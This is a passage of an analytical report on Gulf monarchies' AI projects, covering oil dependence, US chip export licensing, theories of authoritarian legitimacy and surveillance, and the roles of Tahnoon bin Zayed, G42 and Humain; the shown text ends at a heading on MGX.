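# AI projects of the Gulf monarchies: regime legitimacy, economic diversification and bargaining over chips

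## Background: ruling families, oil income and American chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are hereditary monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula that grew rich by exporting oil and gas. Since the late 2010s their rulers have put part of that wealth into artificial intelligence. They have set up state-backed companies and a university for AI, and developed language models that work in Arabic. They are also building data centres that few places outside the United States and China can match. Members of the ruling families direct much of this work. The projects need a type of computer chip that the two countries cannot make at home. American companies design these chips, and the US government decides on what terms foreigners may buy them.

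### Who rules

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, where Abu Dhabi and Dubai each hold a veto over substantive decisions. The council chooses a president from among its members, and since independence in 1971 it has always chosen the ruler of Abu Dhabi. The current president is Mohamed bin Zayed, head of the Al Nahyan family. The ruler of Dubai serves as prime minister.

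Under the UAE's constitution, each emirate owns the oil and gas in its territory, and nearly all of the oil is in Abu Dhabi. The International Monetary Fund's regular review of the country, *United Arab Emirates 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), shows that the federal government handled only 69.1 billion dirhams in 2024, while all the country's governments together took in 564.4 billion. (A dirham and a Saudi riyal are each worth about 27 US cents.) The UAE's AI programme is therefore mostly Abu Dhabi's. Its central figure is Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. In *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Ilan Zalayat (2026) notes that Tahnoon oversees both AI development and the intelligence services.

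Saudi Arabia's king is Salman bin Abdulaziz of the Al Saud family, but his son Mohammed bin Salman runs the country. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Crown Prince* (2026) gives the son's titles as crown prince, prime minister and chairman of the Council of Economic and Development Affairs. He also chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the main Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Neither country has a legislature that could refuse its ruler money.

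Many people living under these ruling families are not citizens. The IMF (2026) puts the Saudi population at 35.3 million, and the Saudi statistics authority counted about 56 per cent of residents as citizens in mid-2024. Citizens are a small minority in the UAE, whose population the IMF puts at 11.465 million. The UAE authorities rarely publish a count of citizens. An official estimate for 2010 put them at about 948,000 of some 8.3 million residents, and most estimates since then have stayed near one in ten.

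### Living on oil

A rentier state lives mainly on income from selling a resource abroad rather than on taxes. Zalayat describes the Gulf version as an exchange in which the ruler provides welfare, subsidies and public-sector jobs, and the citizens accept his rule without a say in it. Zalayat also describes the rentier state as levying no taxes, which is no longer true of Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Saudi Arabia charges 15 per cent value-added tax, and the UAE has had a corporate tax since 2023. Neither taxes salaries, though, and both budgets still depend heavily on oil.

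Saudi Arabia's non-oil revenue rose from 166 billion riyals in 2015 to 505 billion in 2025, according to finance ministry figures in Xinhua's *السعودية تتوقع نفقات بـ370 مليار دولار وإيرادات بـ320 مليار دولار في 2027* (2026). Total revenue in 2025 was about 1.1 trillion, so oil still supplied more than half. The other figures below come from the two IMF reviews or were calculated by dividing figures in them.

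| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas in state revenue | 53% (2024); 44% projected for 2025 | about 55% (2025) |
| Oil and gas in exports | 26% of goods exports, or 46% without re-exports (2024) | 69% (2026 review) |
| Budget balance, share of GDP | surplus of 6.4% (2024) | deficit of 5.8% (2025) |
| Non-oil deficit before interest, share of non-oil GDP | 17.1% (2024) | 23.3% (2025) |

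The last row is the most informative because it measures the budget gap that would open if the oil money stopped, which is very large in both countries.

The UAE's 53 per cent probably understates the country's dependence on oil. The IMF excludes the sovereign wealth funds' investment income when it calculates the non-oil deficit. Comparing that calculation with the ordinary accounts implies that the funds earned the state roughly 112 billion dirhams in 2024. All of this counts as non-hydrocarbon revenue, although Abu Dhabi built the funds largely from oil. Counting it as oil money instead raises the share to about 73 per cent. It seems fair to read this either as hidden dependence or as a sign that Abu Dhabi is already some way towards living on investment income instead of oil.

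The Saudi figures changed a good deal in 2026, when the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, and diversification explains only part of the change. Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026) reports that the non-oil share of GDP reached 57.7 per cent, the highest on record. Two months earlier, the finance ministry had forecast that oil activity would shrink by 21.8 per cent over the year while the rest of the economy grew by 3.2 per cent, so most of the rise in the non-oil share came from the fall in oil. The export share of 69 per cent was down from 77 per cent in the previous year's review (IMF 2025), but one year's drop is weak evidence of a trend.

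Similarly, the Saudi state's non-oil revenue passed its oil revenue in the third quarter of 2026 for the first time since 2020, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026) reported. This happened partly because non-oil revenue rose by 20 per cent, according to Akhbaar24's *ميزانية الربع الثالث* (2026), and partly because oil revenue fell by 23 per cent. Oil revenue fell in a year when oil was earning well. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026) reports that over nine months the government's oil revenue slipped by 1.3 per cent while the net income of Aramco, the state oil company, rose by 34.2 per cent. The treasury receives its oil money through Aramco's royalties, taxes and dividends, so oil revenue in the budget can fall even when the oil business is doing well.

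The Saudi ruling family faces more financial pressure than Abu Dhabi's. Oil and gas brought the UAE's governments about $82 billion in 2024, or roughly $70,000 per citizen. The Saudi treasury's oil income in 2025 was roughly $160 billion, or about $8,000 per citizen. Both per-citizen figures are rough, and the Emirati one rests on a guess at the number of citizens, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Mohammed bin Salman has much less to distribute per citizen, and he is borrowing to do it. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports an estimated deficit of 245 billion riyals for 2026 and, for 2027, cuts in utility subsidies and a 31 per cent rise in financing costs. Abu Dhabi went into the war with a surplus. In a July 2026 statement carried by TradeArabia, the IMF said it expected the surplus to narrow but high oil prices to limit the decline.

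### What the plans promise

Mohammed bin Salman launched Vision 2030, the Saudi plan for an economy less dependent on oil, in 2016. By 2030, the government was to collect 1 trillion riyals a year in non-oil revenue, the private sector was to grow from 40 to 65 per cent of GDP, and non-oil exports were to rise from 16 to 50 per cent of non-oil GDP. Unemployment among Saudis was to fall from 11.6 to 7 per cent. The country has met the unemployment goal, with a rate of 6.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Non-oil revenue was about half the target five years before the deadline. AI came into the plan later. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, dates the formal commitment to 2019, when the kingdom founded its Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority.

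The UAE moved earlier on AI itself, creating a ministerial post for it in 2017 and then adopting a national strategy to make the country one of the world's leaders in the field by 2031. The strategy has eight objectives, including using AI in government services, training local talent, recruiting researchers from abroad and building a reputation as a place to test new systems. Its first sectors are energy, transport, tourism, health care and cybersecurity, and it cites potential extra growth of up to 335 billion dirhams.

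*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compares the AI strategies of all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). It finds that the governments wrote their strategies from the top down, tied them to economic diversification and preferred ethical principles to binding rules. The strategies show what the governments promise, but they are weak evidence of why, because no government would list keeping the ruling family in power as an objective, even if it were the main one.

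A handful of organisations carry out the plans:

- G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that dates from 2018, builds data centres and sells AI and cloud services.
- MGX, which G42 and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched in 2024, invests in AI companies and infrastructure around the world.
- The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, develops the Falcon language models.
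- The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, trains researchers and builds models of its own.
- Humain, which Mohammed bin Salman set up in May 2025 with backing from the PIF, is the Saudi national AI company.

### Chips and export licences

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, perform thousands of multiplications at once, and a large training run links many thousands of them so closely that they work almost like one machine. Serving the finished model to millions of users takes similar hardware.

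Soliman stresses that this computing power, or compute, comes in grades, so older chips are a poor substitute for the newest ones even in large numbers. He adds that very few companies and countries can produce the top grade. Zalayat overstates the point by calling Nvidia and AMD, both American, the only companies able to produce the chips that large models need. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, Huawei in China sells its own, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most AI chips. The correction changes little for a Gulf buyer, since the best alternatives to Nvidia are also American designs and Huawei's chips lag behind them.

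Selling such chips abroad can require an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send a controlled item to a given buyer. The exporter's application states what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what use. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and may approve the application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan from American designs, and they still apply if the first buyer wants to pass a chip on to someone in another country. For some destinations, licence exceptions let companies ship without a separate application if they meet set terms.

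American officials worry mainly about diversion, in which chips sent to the Gulf, or remote use of them, end up with Chinese users whom Washington wants to exclude. Washington extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the Gulf in 2023 and has rewritten the rules several times since. Officials can attach conditions to a licence, such as the removal of Huawei equipment, which gives them much more to negotiate over than a simple approval or refusal would.

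### Why motives might matter

How far such bargaining can go may depend on why the buyer wants the technology. Political scientists have studied this question most closely for nuclear weapons. Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) compares three models. In the security model, a state seeks the bomb because it faces a military threat, above all a rival's bomb, that it cannot meet in another way. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves the interests of particular people inside the state, such as scientists who want budgets, officers who want a mission and politicians who want support. In the norms model, which others often describe in terms of prestige, a government seeks or renounces the weapon because of what the choice signifies about the country's modernity and identity. Sagan argued that each model explains some cases well and others badly, and that the models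 often imply contradictory policies for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

Sagan's main example of domestic political motives was India, and it shows how one might infer a motive that nobody admits to. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. Under the security model, India should have rushed to build its own bomb or looked for a nuclear protector, but it did neither consistently. It tested a device only in 1974, when recession and riots had pushed support for Indira Gandhi's government to a low. Gandhi made the decision with a few advisers and scientists. The defence minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Her public support then rose by a third within a month. Sagan conceded that this evidence doesn't prove a domestic motive, since Gandhi never explained her reasons.

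Sagan's clues to a state's motive were who took part in the decision, how its timing fitted events at home and abroad, and whether a serious military programme followed. These clues apply only in part to the Gulf. In an absolute monarchy a small circle decides nearly everything, so secrecy and a short guest list reveal little. Where the same man supervises both AI and intelligence, it also helps little to ask whether the security services had a say. *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, a later comparison of several historical cases, concludes that domestic politics and norms matter but that security concerns shape both. If that holds for AI as well, sorting states by motive will be harder than Sagan's three categories suggest.

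If the Gulf AI projects serve domestic politics, the UAE and Saudi Arabia may be easier to bargain with than states that seek nuclear weapons for security. A ruler who wants growth, jobs and standing at home could accept many conditions on who uses his data centres and whose equipment goes into them, provided that they get built. A government that fears a rival's weapon would give up its own only for a guarantee it trusts, and such guarantees are scarce. Sagan noted that, on the security model, American policy can slow the spread of nuclear weapons but not end it. But if an AI project helps to keep a family in power, its ruler might find it just as hard to give up. The nuclear comparison is also inexact, because Washington wanted would-be nuclear states to stop, while it is willing to let the Gulf monarchies go ahead with American hardware and on American terms.

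## How AI projects could help a ruling family keep power

A ruler will fight harder for an AI project if it helps to keep his family in power. *The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) sorts the methods autocrats use to stay in power into legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation persuades ordinary citizens to accept the regime, so that they don't rebel. Repression stops opponents from organising. Co-optation ties officers, businessmen and other powerful people to the ruler, so that the elite doesn't split.

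Gerschewski divided legitimation into two kinds of support. Citizens give "specific support" in return for things the state delivers, such as growth or public order. They give "diffuse support" because of what the regime stands for, and this can come from religion, nationalism, tradition, a leader's charisma or fear of an outside threat.

A Gulf citizen may accept the ruling family because it governs well or because it pays his salary. Gerschewski counts both as specific support, but if the money ran short, the first reason could remain after the second had gone. It makes sense to treat the salary as a payment and to use "legitimation" only for the belief that the family deserves to rule.

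AI projects could plausibly help a ruling family keep power by building pride, bringing in money and expanding surveillance. They could also strengthen one prince against his relatives, which the three pillars only partly cover.

### Pride and proof of competence

A hereditary ruler can't point to an election he has won, so he has to justify his rule in other ways. Christian von Soest and Julia Grauvogel (2017), in *Identity, procedures and performance*, used a survey of country experts to compare governments' claims to legitimacy in 98 states between 1991 and 2010. They distinguished six kinds of claim: a founding myth, an ideology, the leader's personal qualities, the country's role abroad, proper procedures, and performance. Closed autocracies relied mostly on founding myths, ideology and the leader's personal qualities, but regimes of every type also cited the welfare and security they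 provided.

An AI programme suits a Gulf monarchy because it can support several of these claims at once. It counts as a government achievement, displays the ruler's foresight, and places a small country alongside the United States and China. The Middle East Institute describes a change in how the UAE talks about itself, from a latecomer keeping up with modernity to a country that competes as a leader.

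AI projects could also help ruling families make the case for monarchy in the region. *The Arab Spring at 10*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, identifies "enlightened absolutism" as the main rival to democracy in Arab politics since the 2011 uprisings. Supporters of this idea hold that a capable monarch will modernise a country faster than squabbling politicians can. Their argument depends on results, and a national AI company would give them a very visible example.

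Regimes take a risk when they promise results, though. Gerschewski gives the example of East Germany, whose leaders came under pressure in the 1970s to deliver prosperity instead of utopia. Citizens then noticed the gap between the leaders' claims and their own lives. AI may be safer to boast about than prosperity, because few people can check whether their country's language model is good.

### What Emirati pupils took from an earlier campaign

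The most direct evidence on whether such campaigns change citizens' minds comes from Emirati schools, and it predates the AI programmes. Jones (2017), in *Bedouins into Bourgeois*, studied the rulers' attempt to make citizens patriotic and civic-minded but also keen on business. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *For the Emirates, an à la carte Enlightenment?*, she spent 15 months among the country's elites and used surveys, experiments and interviews, including some with a ruling monarch.

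*Study shows which UAE schools have most motivated students*, an article in The National about the research, describes the Applied Technology High Schools. The institute that runs them dates from 2005, when Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, ordered a system to produce scientists, engineers and technicians. Pupils learned in English, did 100 hours of volunteering and took a civics course that the armed forces and police helped design. They also received 500 dirhams a month for attending.

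These schools chose their pupils by examination and interview, so a simple comparison with ordinary state schools would mostly have measured the effect of selection. *Innovators…for the Nation?*, a conference paper on the effects of an Emirati school reform, addressed this with a difference-in-differences design, using 2011 and 2012 surveys of 2,001 young people. The method takes the gap in attitudes between older and younger pupils in the reformed schools and subtracts the same gap in ordinary schools, which removes any fixed difference between the two intakes. The result still depends on the assumption that, without the reform, both groups would have changed by the same amount as they grew older.

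The reform made pupils more nationalistic, but those who went through it were also much more likely to believe that citizens have a right to a government job and less inclined to start a company.

Jones warned in The National that steering teenagers towards the nuclear and semiconductor industries, where they pictured themselves as leaders, might create "a super-entitled citizen". The schools' managing director replied that Emiratis now had to start at the bottom and work their way up.

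A ruling family might accept citizens who are patriotic but uninterested in politics, but these findings suggest that it would have to support them financially. If national pride makes young people feel more entitled to a state salary, a prestigious AI programme could increase the demands that the programme's income is supposed to meet. This inference applies evidence from a school reform to AI programmes more than a decade later, and it needs testing.

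Jones's school research had support from a foundation named after Sheikh Saud bin Saqr Al Qasimi, who rules Ras Al Khaimah, one of the smaller emirates. She also talked with the sheikh, and these ties raise a question about her independence. Her findings hardly flatter the government, but Al-Rasheed, reviewing the book for the London School of Economics, objected that it overlooked about a hundred educated Emiratis whom the state had detained since 2011 for demanding political rights.

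### Who gets the credit

Even a popular project may not make the ruler more popular. *Adviser to the King* (Jones, 2019) reports three experiments in which students in Kuwait, another Gulf monarchy, each read an invented news story about a government reform. In the first, with 281 women, some of the stories mentioned that international experts were helping. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the reform averaged 0.67 without the experts and 0.63 with them. Patriotism was also lower with the experts (0.96, compared with 0.99), but optimism about technological progress was higher (0.66, compared with 0.57).

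The second experiment, with 200 women, varied the experts' nationality. Students supported the reform equally when the experts were Kuwaiti or Chinese, and less when they were American. They were most confident that the reform would succeed when the experts were Chinese.

The experiments found small effects among students judging hypothetical reforms in education and traffic. Kuwait also has a much livelier parliamentary tradition than the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Still, Gulf AI projects advertise their American partners, and the experiments give some reason to think that citizens could become more hopeful about technology without crediting their rulers.

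Jones's interviews with more than 65 advisers point to another drawback of relying on foreign experts. The advisers spoke frankly at the start of a project, then learned to exaggerate successes and keep their doubts to themselves. One consultant told a group of Emirati officials that no country had reformed its schools without years of work. They answered, "Excellent! Then we will be the first." If AI projects follow this pattern, their announced timetables will be much too short, whatever the rulers' motives.

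### Why opinion polls settle little

Even a large survey could not easily show whether AI makes Gulf citizens think better of their rulers. According to The Loop's *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying*, researchers have trouble getting access, and respondents who fear surveillance censor themselves. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) compared direct questions in China with list experiments, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can identify their view of any one. Direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points, and no such correction exists for an ordinary Gulf poll.

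A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found more trust in AI in emerging economies, a group that included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, than in advanced ones. But about nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, so a sample that mirrors the population provides little evidence about citizens' views. People can also trust AI without crediting the ruling family for it.

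*The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* (Toukan, 2025) cites the Arab Barometer, a regional survey, as evidence that support for authoritarian government is growing. The survey's recent rounds didn't cover the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so they can't show what citizens there think.

Gerschewski suggested instead using protests, the judgment of country experts, or the gap between official promises and reality. Protest counts are weak evidence here, because frightened people stay at home whether or not they are content. The gap between promises and reality is easier to observe, and if an AI programme has published targets, researchers can compare them with its results.

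### Paying for the bargain

*The Rentier State* (1987), edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, set out the classic theory of how oil money shapes politics. Beblawi's rentier state depends on foreign income and meets three other conditions: rent, meaning income that comes from owning a resource more than from work, dominates the economy; few people produce it, while most only distribute or spend it; and the government is its main recipient. Luciani counted a country as an "allocation state" if it drew more than 40 per cent of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources and its spending made up a large part of the economy. The UAE and Saudi Arabia still qualify, with more than half of their revenue coming from such sources in the latest full-year figures.

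Luciani argued that a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes doesn't need their consent either. A citizen who feels they get too little will usually do better by seeking a bigger share for themselves than by joining others to change the system.

A data-centre business could fit Beblawi's definition of a rentier state well. Foreign companies would pay to use the computers, a small staff would run them, and a state-owned company would collect the money. Exports would become more diverse while the relationship between ruler and citizen stayed the same. A ruling family might well prefer this to diversification through thousands of private firms, whose owners would have their own money and might expect a say in how the state taxed them. Zalayat argues that Gulf rulers present AI as a way to preserve welfare and subsidies, through new state revenue and well-paid jobs. However, computing may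 not earn anything like an oil rent, because data-centre operators have to keep buying new chips.

The bargain was already under some strain in the UAE before the largest AI projects began. A Carnegie Endowment analysis argues that Emiratis put up with unpopular social changes, such as the switch to a Western weekend announced in 2021, because they expected a public job and a comfortable retirement, and that labour reforms then undercut this expectation. The Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI) describes citizens' dismay at a visa that let graduates of the world's 500 top-ranked universities, the kind of foreign recruits an AI industry needs, come to look for work. Most of the federal universities that Emiratis attend were not on the list.

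Money can also buy the loyalty of the elite, which Gerschewski calls co-optation. Data centres need land, buildings, power lines and cooling plants, so a ruler can reward established business families with contracts, partnerships and board seats.

Some Gulf state companies make good profits, which classic rentier theory doesn't explain, since it implies that states that hand out money freely should run bad companies. Steffen Hertog's *Defying the Resource Curse* (2010) explained these exceptions, such as the Saudi petrochemicals company SABIC, by how rulers treated them. The Gulf monarchies had no populist past of promising factory jobs to the masses, and their rulers had enough freedom to protect chosen managers from ministries and favour-seekers. These managers answered to the rulers and had commercial goals.

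Hertog's account is a reason to take G42 and Humain seriously as businesses, but it also implies limits on what they can do for citizens directly, because a company that hires people to keep them content won't stay efficient for long. If the AI companies are run like SABIC, they should support the social bargain by paying dividends to the state, which can then spend the money on public jobs.

### Surveillance

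Gerschewski classifies surveillance as low-intensity repression, which is less visible than mass arrests and aims to stop opposition early. AI makes surveillance cheaper because software can match faces across thousands of cameras, transcribe phone calls and search private messages, work that once needed large numbers of trusted officers.

The best-known Emirati case is ToTok, a messaging app that spread quickly in 2019, helped by the UAE's blocks on voice calls through WhatsApp and Skype. In December that year the New York Times reported, citing American officials familiar with a classified assessment, that the Emirati government was using the app to track its users' conversations, movements and contacts. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who examined the app, found that it contained no hidden malicious code and that users had granted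 it access to their contacts, location, microphone and camera. ToTok's makers denied that it was a spying tool.

ToTok needed little AI to collect this information, and it matters here mainly because of its link to G42. The Associated Press reported that company records listed G42 as the sole registered shareholder of the firm behind the app. G42 also created Presight, a data-analysis company that joined the Abu Dhabi stock exchange in 2023 and whose customers include public-safety agencies.

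Police in the Gulf were using surveillance technology before large language models became popular. Abu Dhabi launched a citywide camera system called Falcon Eye in 2016, and Dubai's police launched Oyoon ("eyes"), which uses facial recognition, in 2018. In Saudi Arabia, the authority that sets AI policy also includes the National Information Center, which manages government databases on residents. All of these systems have ordinary uses, such as catching thieves and managing traffic, and these facts don't show how often officials use them against critics.

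Gulf AI rules are mostly voluntary, so critics have little legal protection. Toukan warns that governments with a record of using technology against dissidents could use AI to strengthen their hold on power.

Even so, surveillance is a poor explanation for the largest projects. Facial recognition for a country of 11 million people doesn't need a gigawatt-scale data centre, and renting computers to American companies doesn't help a ruler monitor his own citizens. Surveillance better explains the smaller systems that governments keep for themselves.

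### Advantage within the family

Gulf ruling families have traditionally divided the main offices of state among their members. Michael Herb argued in *All in the Family* (1999) that this explains why so many of the monarchies survived. In his account, princes who each hold a ministry have something to lose, so they have a reason to settle succession disputes among themselves. Writing about elites in general, Gerschewski makes the related point that a ruler has to keep any single subordinate from growing too strong.

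AI was a new field that no member of the ruling family already controlled. The prince put in charge of it gains a budget, jobs to hand out, access to data and regular meetings with foreign presidents and chief executives.

AI projects can't explain much about Mohammed bin Salman's rise in Saudi Arabia. He became crown prince in 2017 and had already removed his main rivals when he founded the AI company Humain eight years later. At most, the company helps him keep control of a growing part of the economy.

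Abu Dhabi's case is harder to interpret. In 2023 Mohamed bin Zayed made his son Khaled the emirate's crown prince, ahead of his brothers, and named two of those brothers, Tahnoon and Hazza, deputy rulers. Tahnoon's control of AI could give him a power base of his own. It could also be a reward that keeps a capable brother loyal to the new line of succession, or the president may just think Tahnoon is the best man for the job. The family doesn't discuss these matters in public, so outsiders' explanations are mostly guesses.

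### The rulers' own account

Officials give economic reasons for the AI projects first. Mohamed bin Zayed told a government summit in 2015 that if the UAE invested well, it would celebrate the day it shipped its last barrel of oil. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, has spoken of exporting data instead of oil. Officials also cite sovereignty. Zalayat quotes the Emirati economy minister, Abdulla bin Touq Al Marri, who in 2025 compared AI spending to spending on defence and cybersecurity.

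Mohammed bin Salman has presented himself as a modern manager, saying that his government tries to learn fast and surround itself with "smart people". Jones counts this remark among Gulf rulers' efforts to show they take their countries' problems seriously.

Rulers seldom mention their own survival, but Sheikh Saud did in June 2011, four months after Egyptians forced out their president, Hosni Mubarak. He told Jones that Gulf rulers had to prove they were "not like Mubarak", and compared himself to a chief executive who can be "thrown out if he doesn't deliver". This is direct evidence that at least one Emirati ruler connected performance with keeping his throne. But he was speaking about government in general, years before the AI programmes, and he runs a minor emirate with little oil, so the men who direct the AI projects may think differently.

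### How to tell these purposes apart

Each purpose implies a different kind of project and a different reaction to American conditions.

| Purpose | What the project should look like | What would count against it | Condition the ruler would resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | Publicity aimed at citizens in Arabic; national models; funding that continues despite losses | Promotion mainly in English to investors; quiet closure of showpieces | Loss of the national brand or visible foreign control |
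| Income for citizens | Paying foreign customers; dividends to the state; quick cuts to loss-making units | Years of subsidy with no route to profit | Limits on size or on whom the company may serve |
| Rewards for the elite | Contracts and board seats for well-connected local families | Open tenders and few local partners | Outside scrutiny of contracts and ownership |
| Surveillance | Police and intelligence services as early customers; state access to local data | Capacity that foreign tenants control and encrypt | Inspection of domestic systems |
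| Family advantage | Separate companies under different princes; reshuffles when a prince loses favour | Mergers that cut across princes' interests | Transfer of control to a rival or an independent board |

Ordinary industrial policy could also explain the AI projects. A government that only wanted growth would spend in stages, expect a return and drop what failed, but a government seeking new state income would behave in much the same way. The difference should show in what happens to the profits and in whether the state lets private competitors take business from its own companies.

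A royal chairman does not show that an AI project is meant to keep the family in power, because the efficient state companies Hertog described also reported to the top leadership. Grand announcements could come from pride or from the overconfidence that Jones found among Gulf rulers. Decisions that force a ruler to choose are better evidence, such as whether he keeps paying for a national model after a better foreign one becomes available, or which of Washington's demands he refuses.

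### Objections

Legitimacy can't explain a monarch's AI projects if it fits every outcome, so that a successful AI company is taken as proof of his competence and one that loses money as a prestige project. *Seeing Like an Autocrat* (2015), an article based on research inside Emirati palaces, instead traces the rulers' enthusiasm for Western-style reform to the time they spent in the West when young, which left them with fixed ideas about how modern, productive people behave. On this view, a sheikh may build an AI university because he sincerely believes in it, even at some risk to his position.

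The objection is sound, so a project's existence alone is not enough to infer the ruler's motive. But the project can still help his family keep power, since even a university he founded out of conviction can make them look competent. In bargaining, his motive may matter less than which parts of the project he refuses to give up.

AI could also damage the bargain with citizens by destroying jobs. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) puts youth unemployment in Saudi Arabia at around 15 per cent and the average graduate's search for work at forty weeks. It also cites research from a Saudi energy institute that found women and young people most exposed to displacement by AI. A finished data centre creates few jobs to replace those lost.

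Job losses from AI would probably be much more dangerous for the Saudi rulers than for Abu Dhabi's. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in the UAE. If AI replaces workers there, the first to lose their jobs would be foreigners, who have no claim to Emirati welfare and often need a job to stay in the country. The state can keep employing citizens whether or not it needs them, as long as it has the money. Saudi Arabia has far more citizens to support and much less oil income per citizen, and it has spent years moving them into the kind of private-sector jobs that AI may now threaten.

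The last objection is Zalayat's argument that a class of educated specialists with skills in demand worldwide will be harder to satisfy with welfare than earlier generations were. Educated citizens have already made political demands in the UAE, where more than 130 Emiratis, including academics and lawyers, petitioned in March 2011 for an elected parliament with real powers. Arrests and a mass trial followed. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 defendants to life in prison, many of whom had been imprisoned since the earlier trial.

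Jones found that the Emirati campaign had raised patriotism and interest in volunteering without provoking demands for democracy, although Al-Rasheed's review mentions that young people want political involvement. Education and obedience can apparently coexist for a long time, especially where people know what happened to the petitioners. A large share of the Gulf's AI specialists are foreigners, who can't ask for a vote. Because they can leave, the ruling families have to keep them happy with pay, research budgets and computers. The families depend on Washington for the computers.

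## Abu Dhabi's companies and funds: G42, MGX and Stargate UAE

American officials bargaining with Abu Dhabi over chips deal mostly with Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, who has lobbied for chips in Washington in person. He also chairs the council that sets AI policy, the company that builds the data centres and the fund that invests in AI abroad.

### Tahnoon's offices

Mohamed bin Zayed created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in January 2024, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi rather than as federal president. It draws up the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. The guest list in Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub* gives Crown Prince Khaled, the president's son, as the council's vice-chairman and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, as a member. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao,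 was also a founding member, so G42 helps write the policy it works under. A competitor with a complaint would in effect have to take it to G42's chairman.

Tahnoon's financial roles extend well beyond AI. He chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign wealth fund, as well as the country's biggest bank and its biggest listed conglomerate. He used to chair another state fund, ADQ, which Abu Dhabi has since folded into L'imad, a new fund chaired by Crown Prince Khaled.

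In *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, Alexander (2026) argues that centralised rule let some Gulf states commit to AI sooner than most countries. He also warns that depending on a few royals and officials can lead states to fund unproductive projects or suddenly reverse a policy. For American negotiators, this concentration of power means that Tahnoon can promise security safeguards, a change of supplier and investment in the United States at a single meeting, but also that they would have little to fall back on if he lost his position.

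### G42: a private company close to the state

Tahnoon formed G42 in 2018. It started with data analysis and cloud computing, moved into health care during the COVID-19 pandemic, and later developed language models and invested in data centres.

Mubadala became a shareholder in G42 by contributing two of its own companies. The American private-equity firm Silver Lake bought a minority stake in 2021. Microsoft followed in April 2024, after G42 had agreed to give up its Chinese suppliers, with a partnership that the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* values at $1.5 billion. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in July that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors.

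Writers disagree about what kind of company G42 is. Alexander treats it as private, Zalayat calls it semi-governmental, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), says Tahnoon controls it. All three descriptions could be accurate in a monarchy where the ruler's brother runs both private companies and state funds.

Who owns G42 matters for the theory that AI will pay for citizens' welfare, because the company's profits would reach the state only to the extent that Mubadala or another public body owns shares. The rest would go to Microsoft, Silver Lake and the other owners, who may include Tahnoon.

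Most of G42's AI business runs through three units. Core42 sells cloud computing and AI services. G42 formed it in 2023 by merging its cloud business, a research laboratory and an IT services firm. Khazna builds and runs data centres. Alexander reports that G42 and MGX own it and that it runs most data centres in the UAE. Presight, a listed data-analysis company, works largely for governments and state-owned firms.

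Much of this income comes from the Emirati state. Core42 and Microsoft agreed in 2025 to run a cloud system for Abu Dhabi's government, which planned to spend 13 billion dirhams by 2027 on digital services and AI. Presight owns 51 per cent of AIQ, which makes AI software for the energy industry. The national oil company, ADNOC, owns the rest, and in 2025 it gave AIQ a $340 million contract. Such sales count as non-oil activity in official statistics even though an oil company pays for them.

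G42 doesn't publish accounts for the whole group, so outsiders can't tell how much it earns abroad. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, clearly wants to earn a larger share there. In October 2026 he presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. This suggests that exports are still more of a plan than a main source of revenue.

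### MGX: investing other people's money

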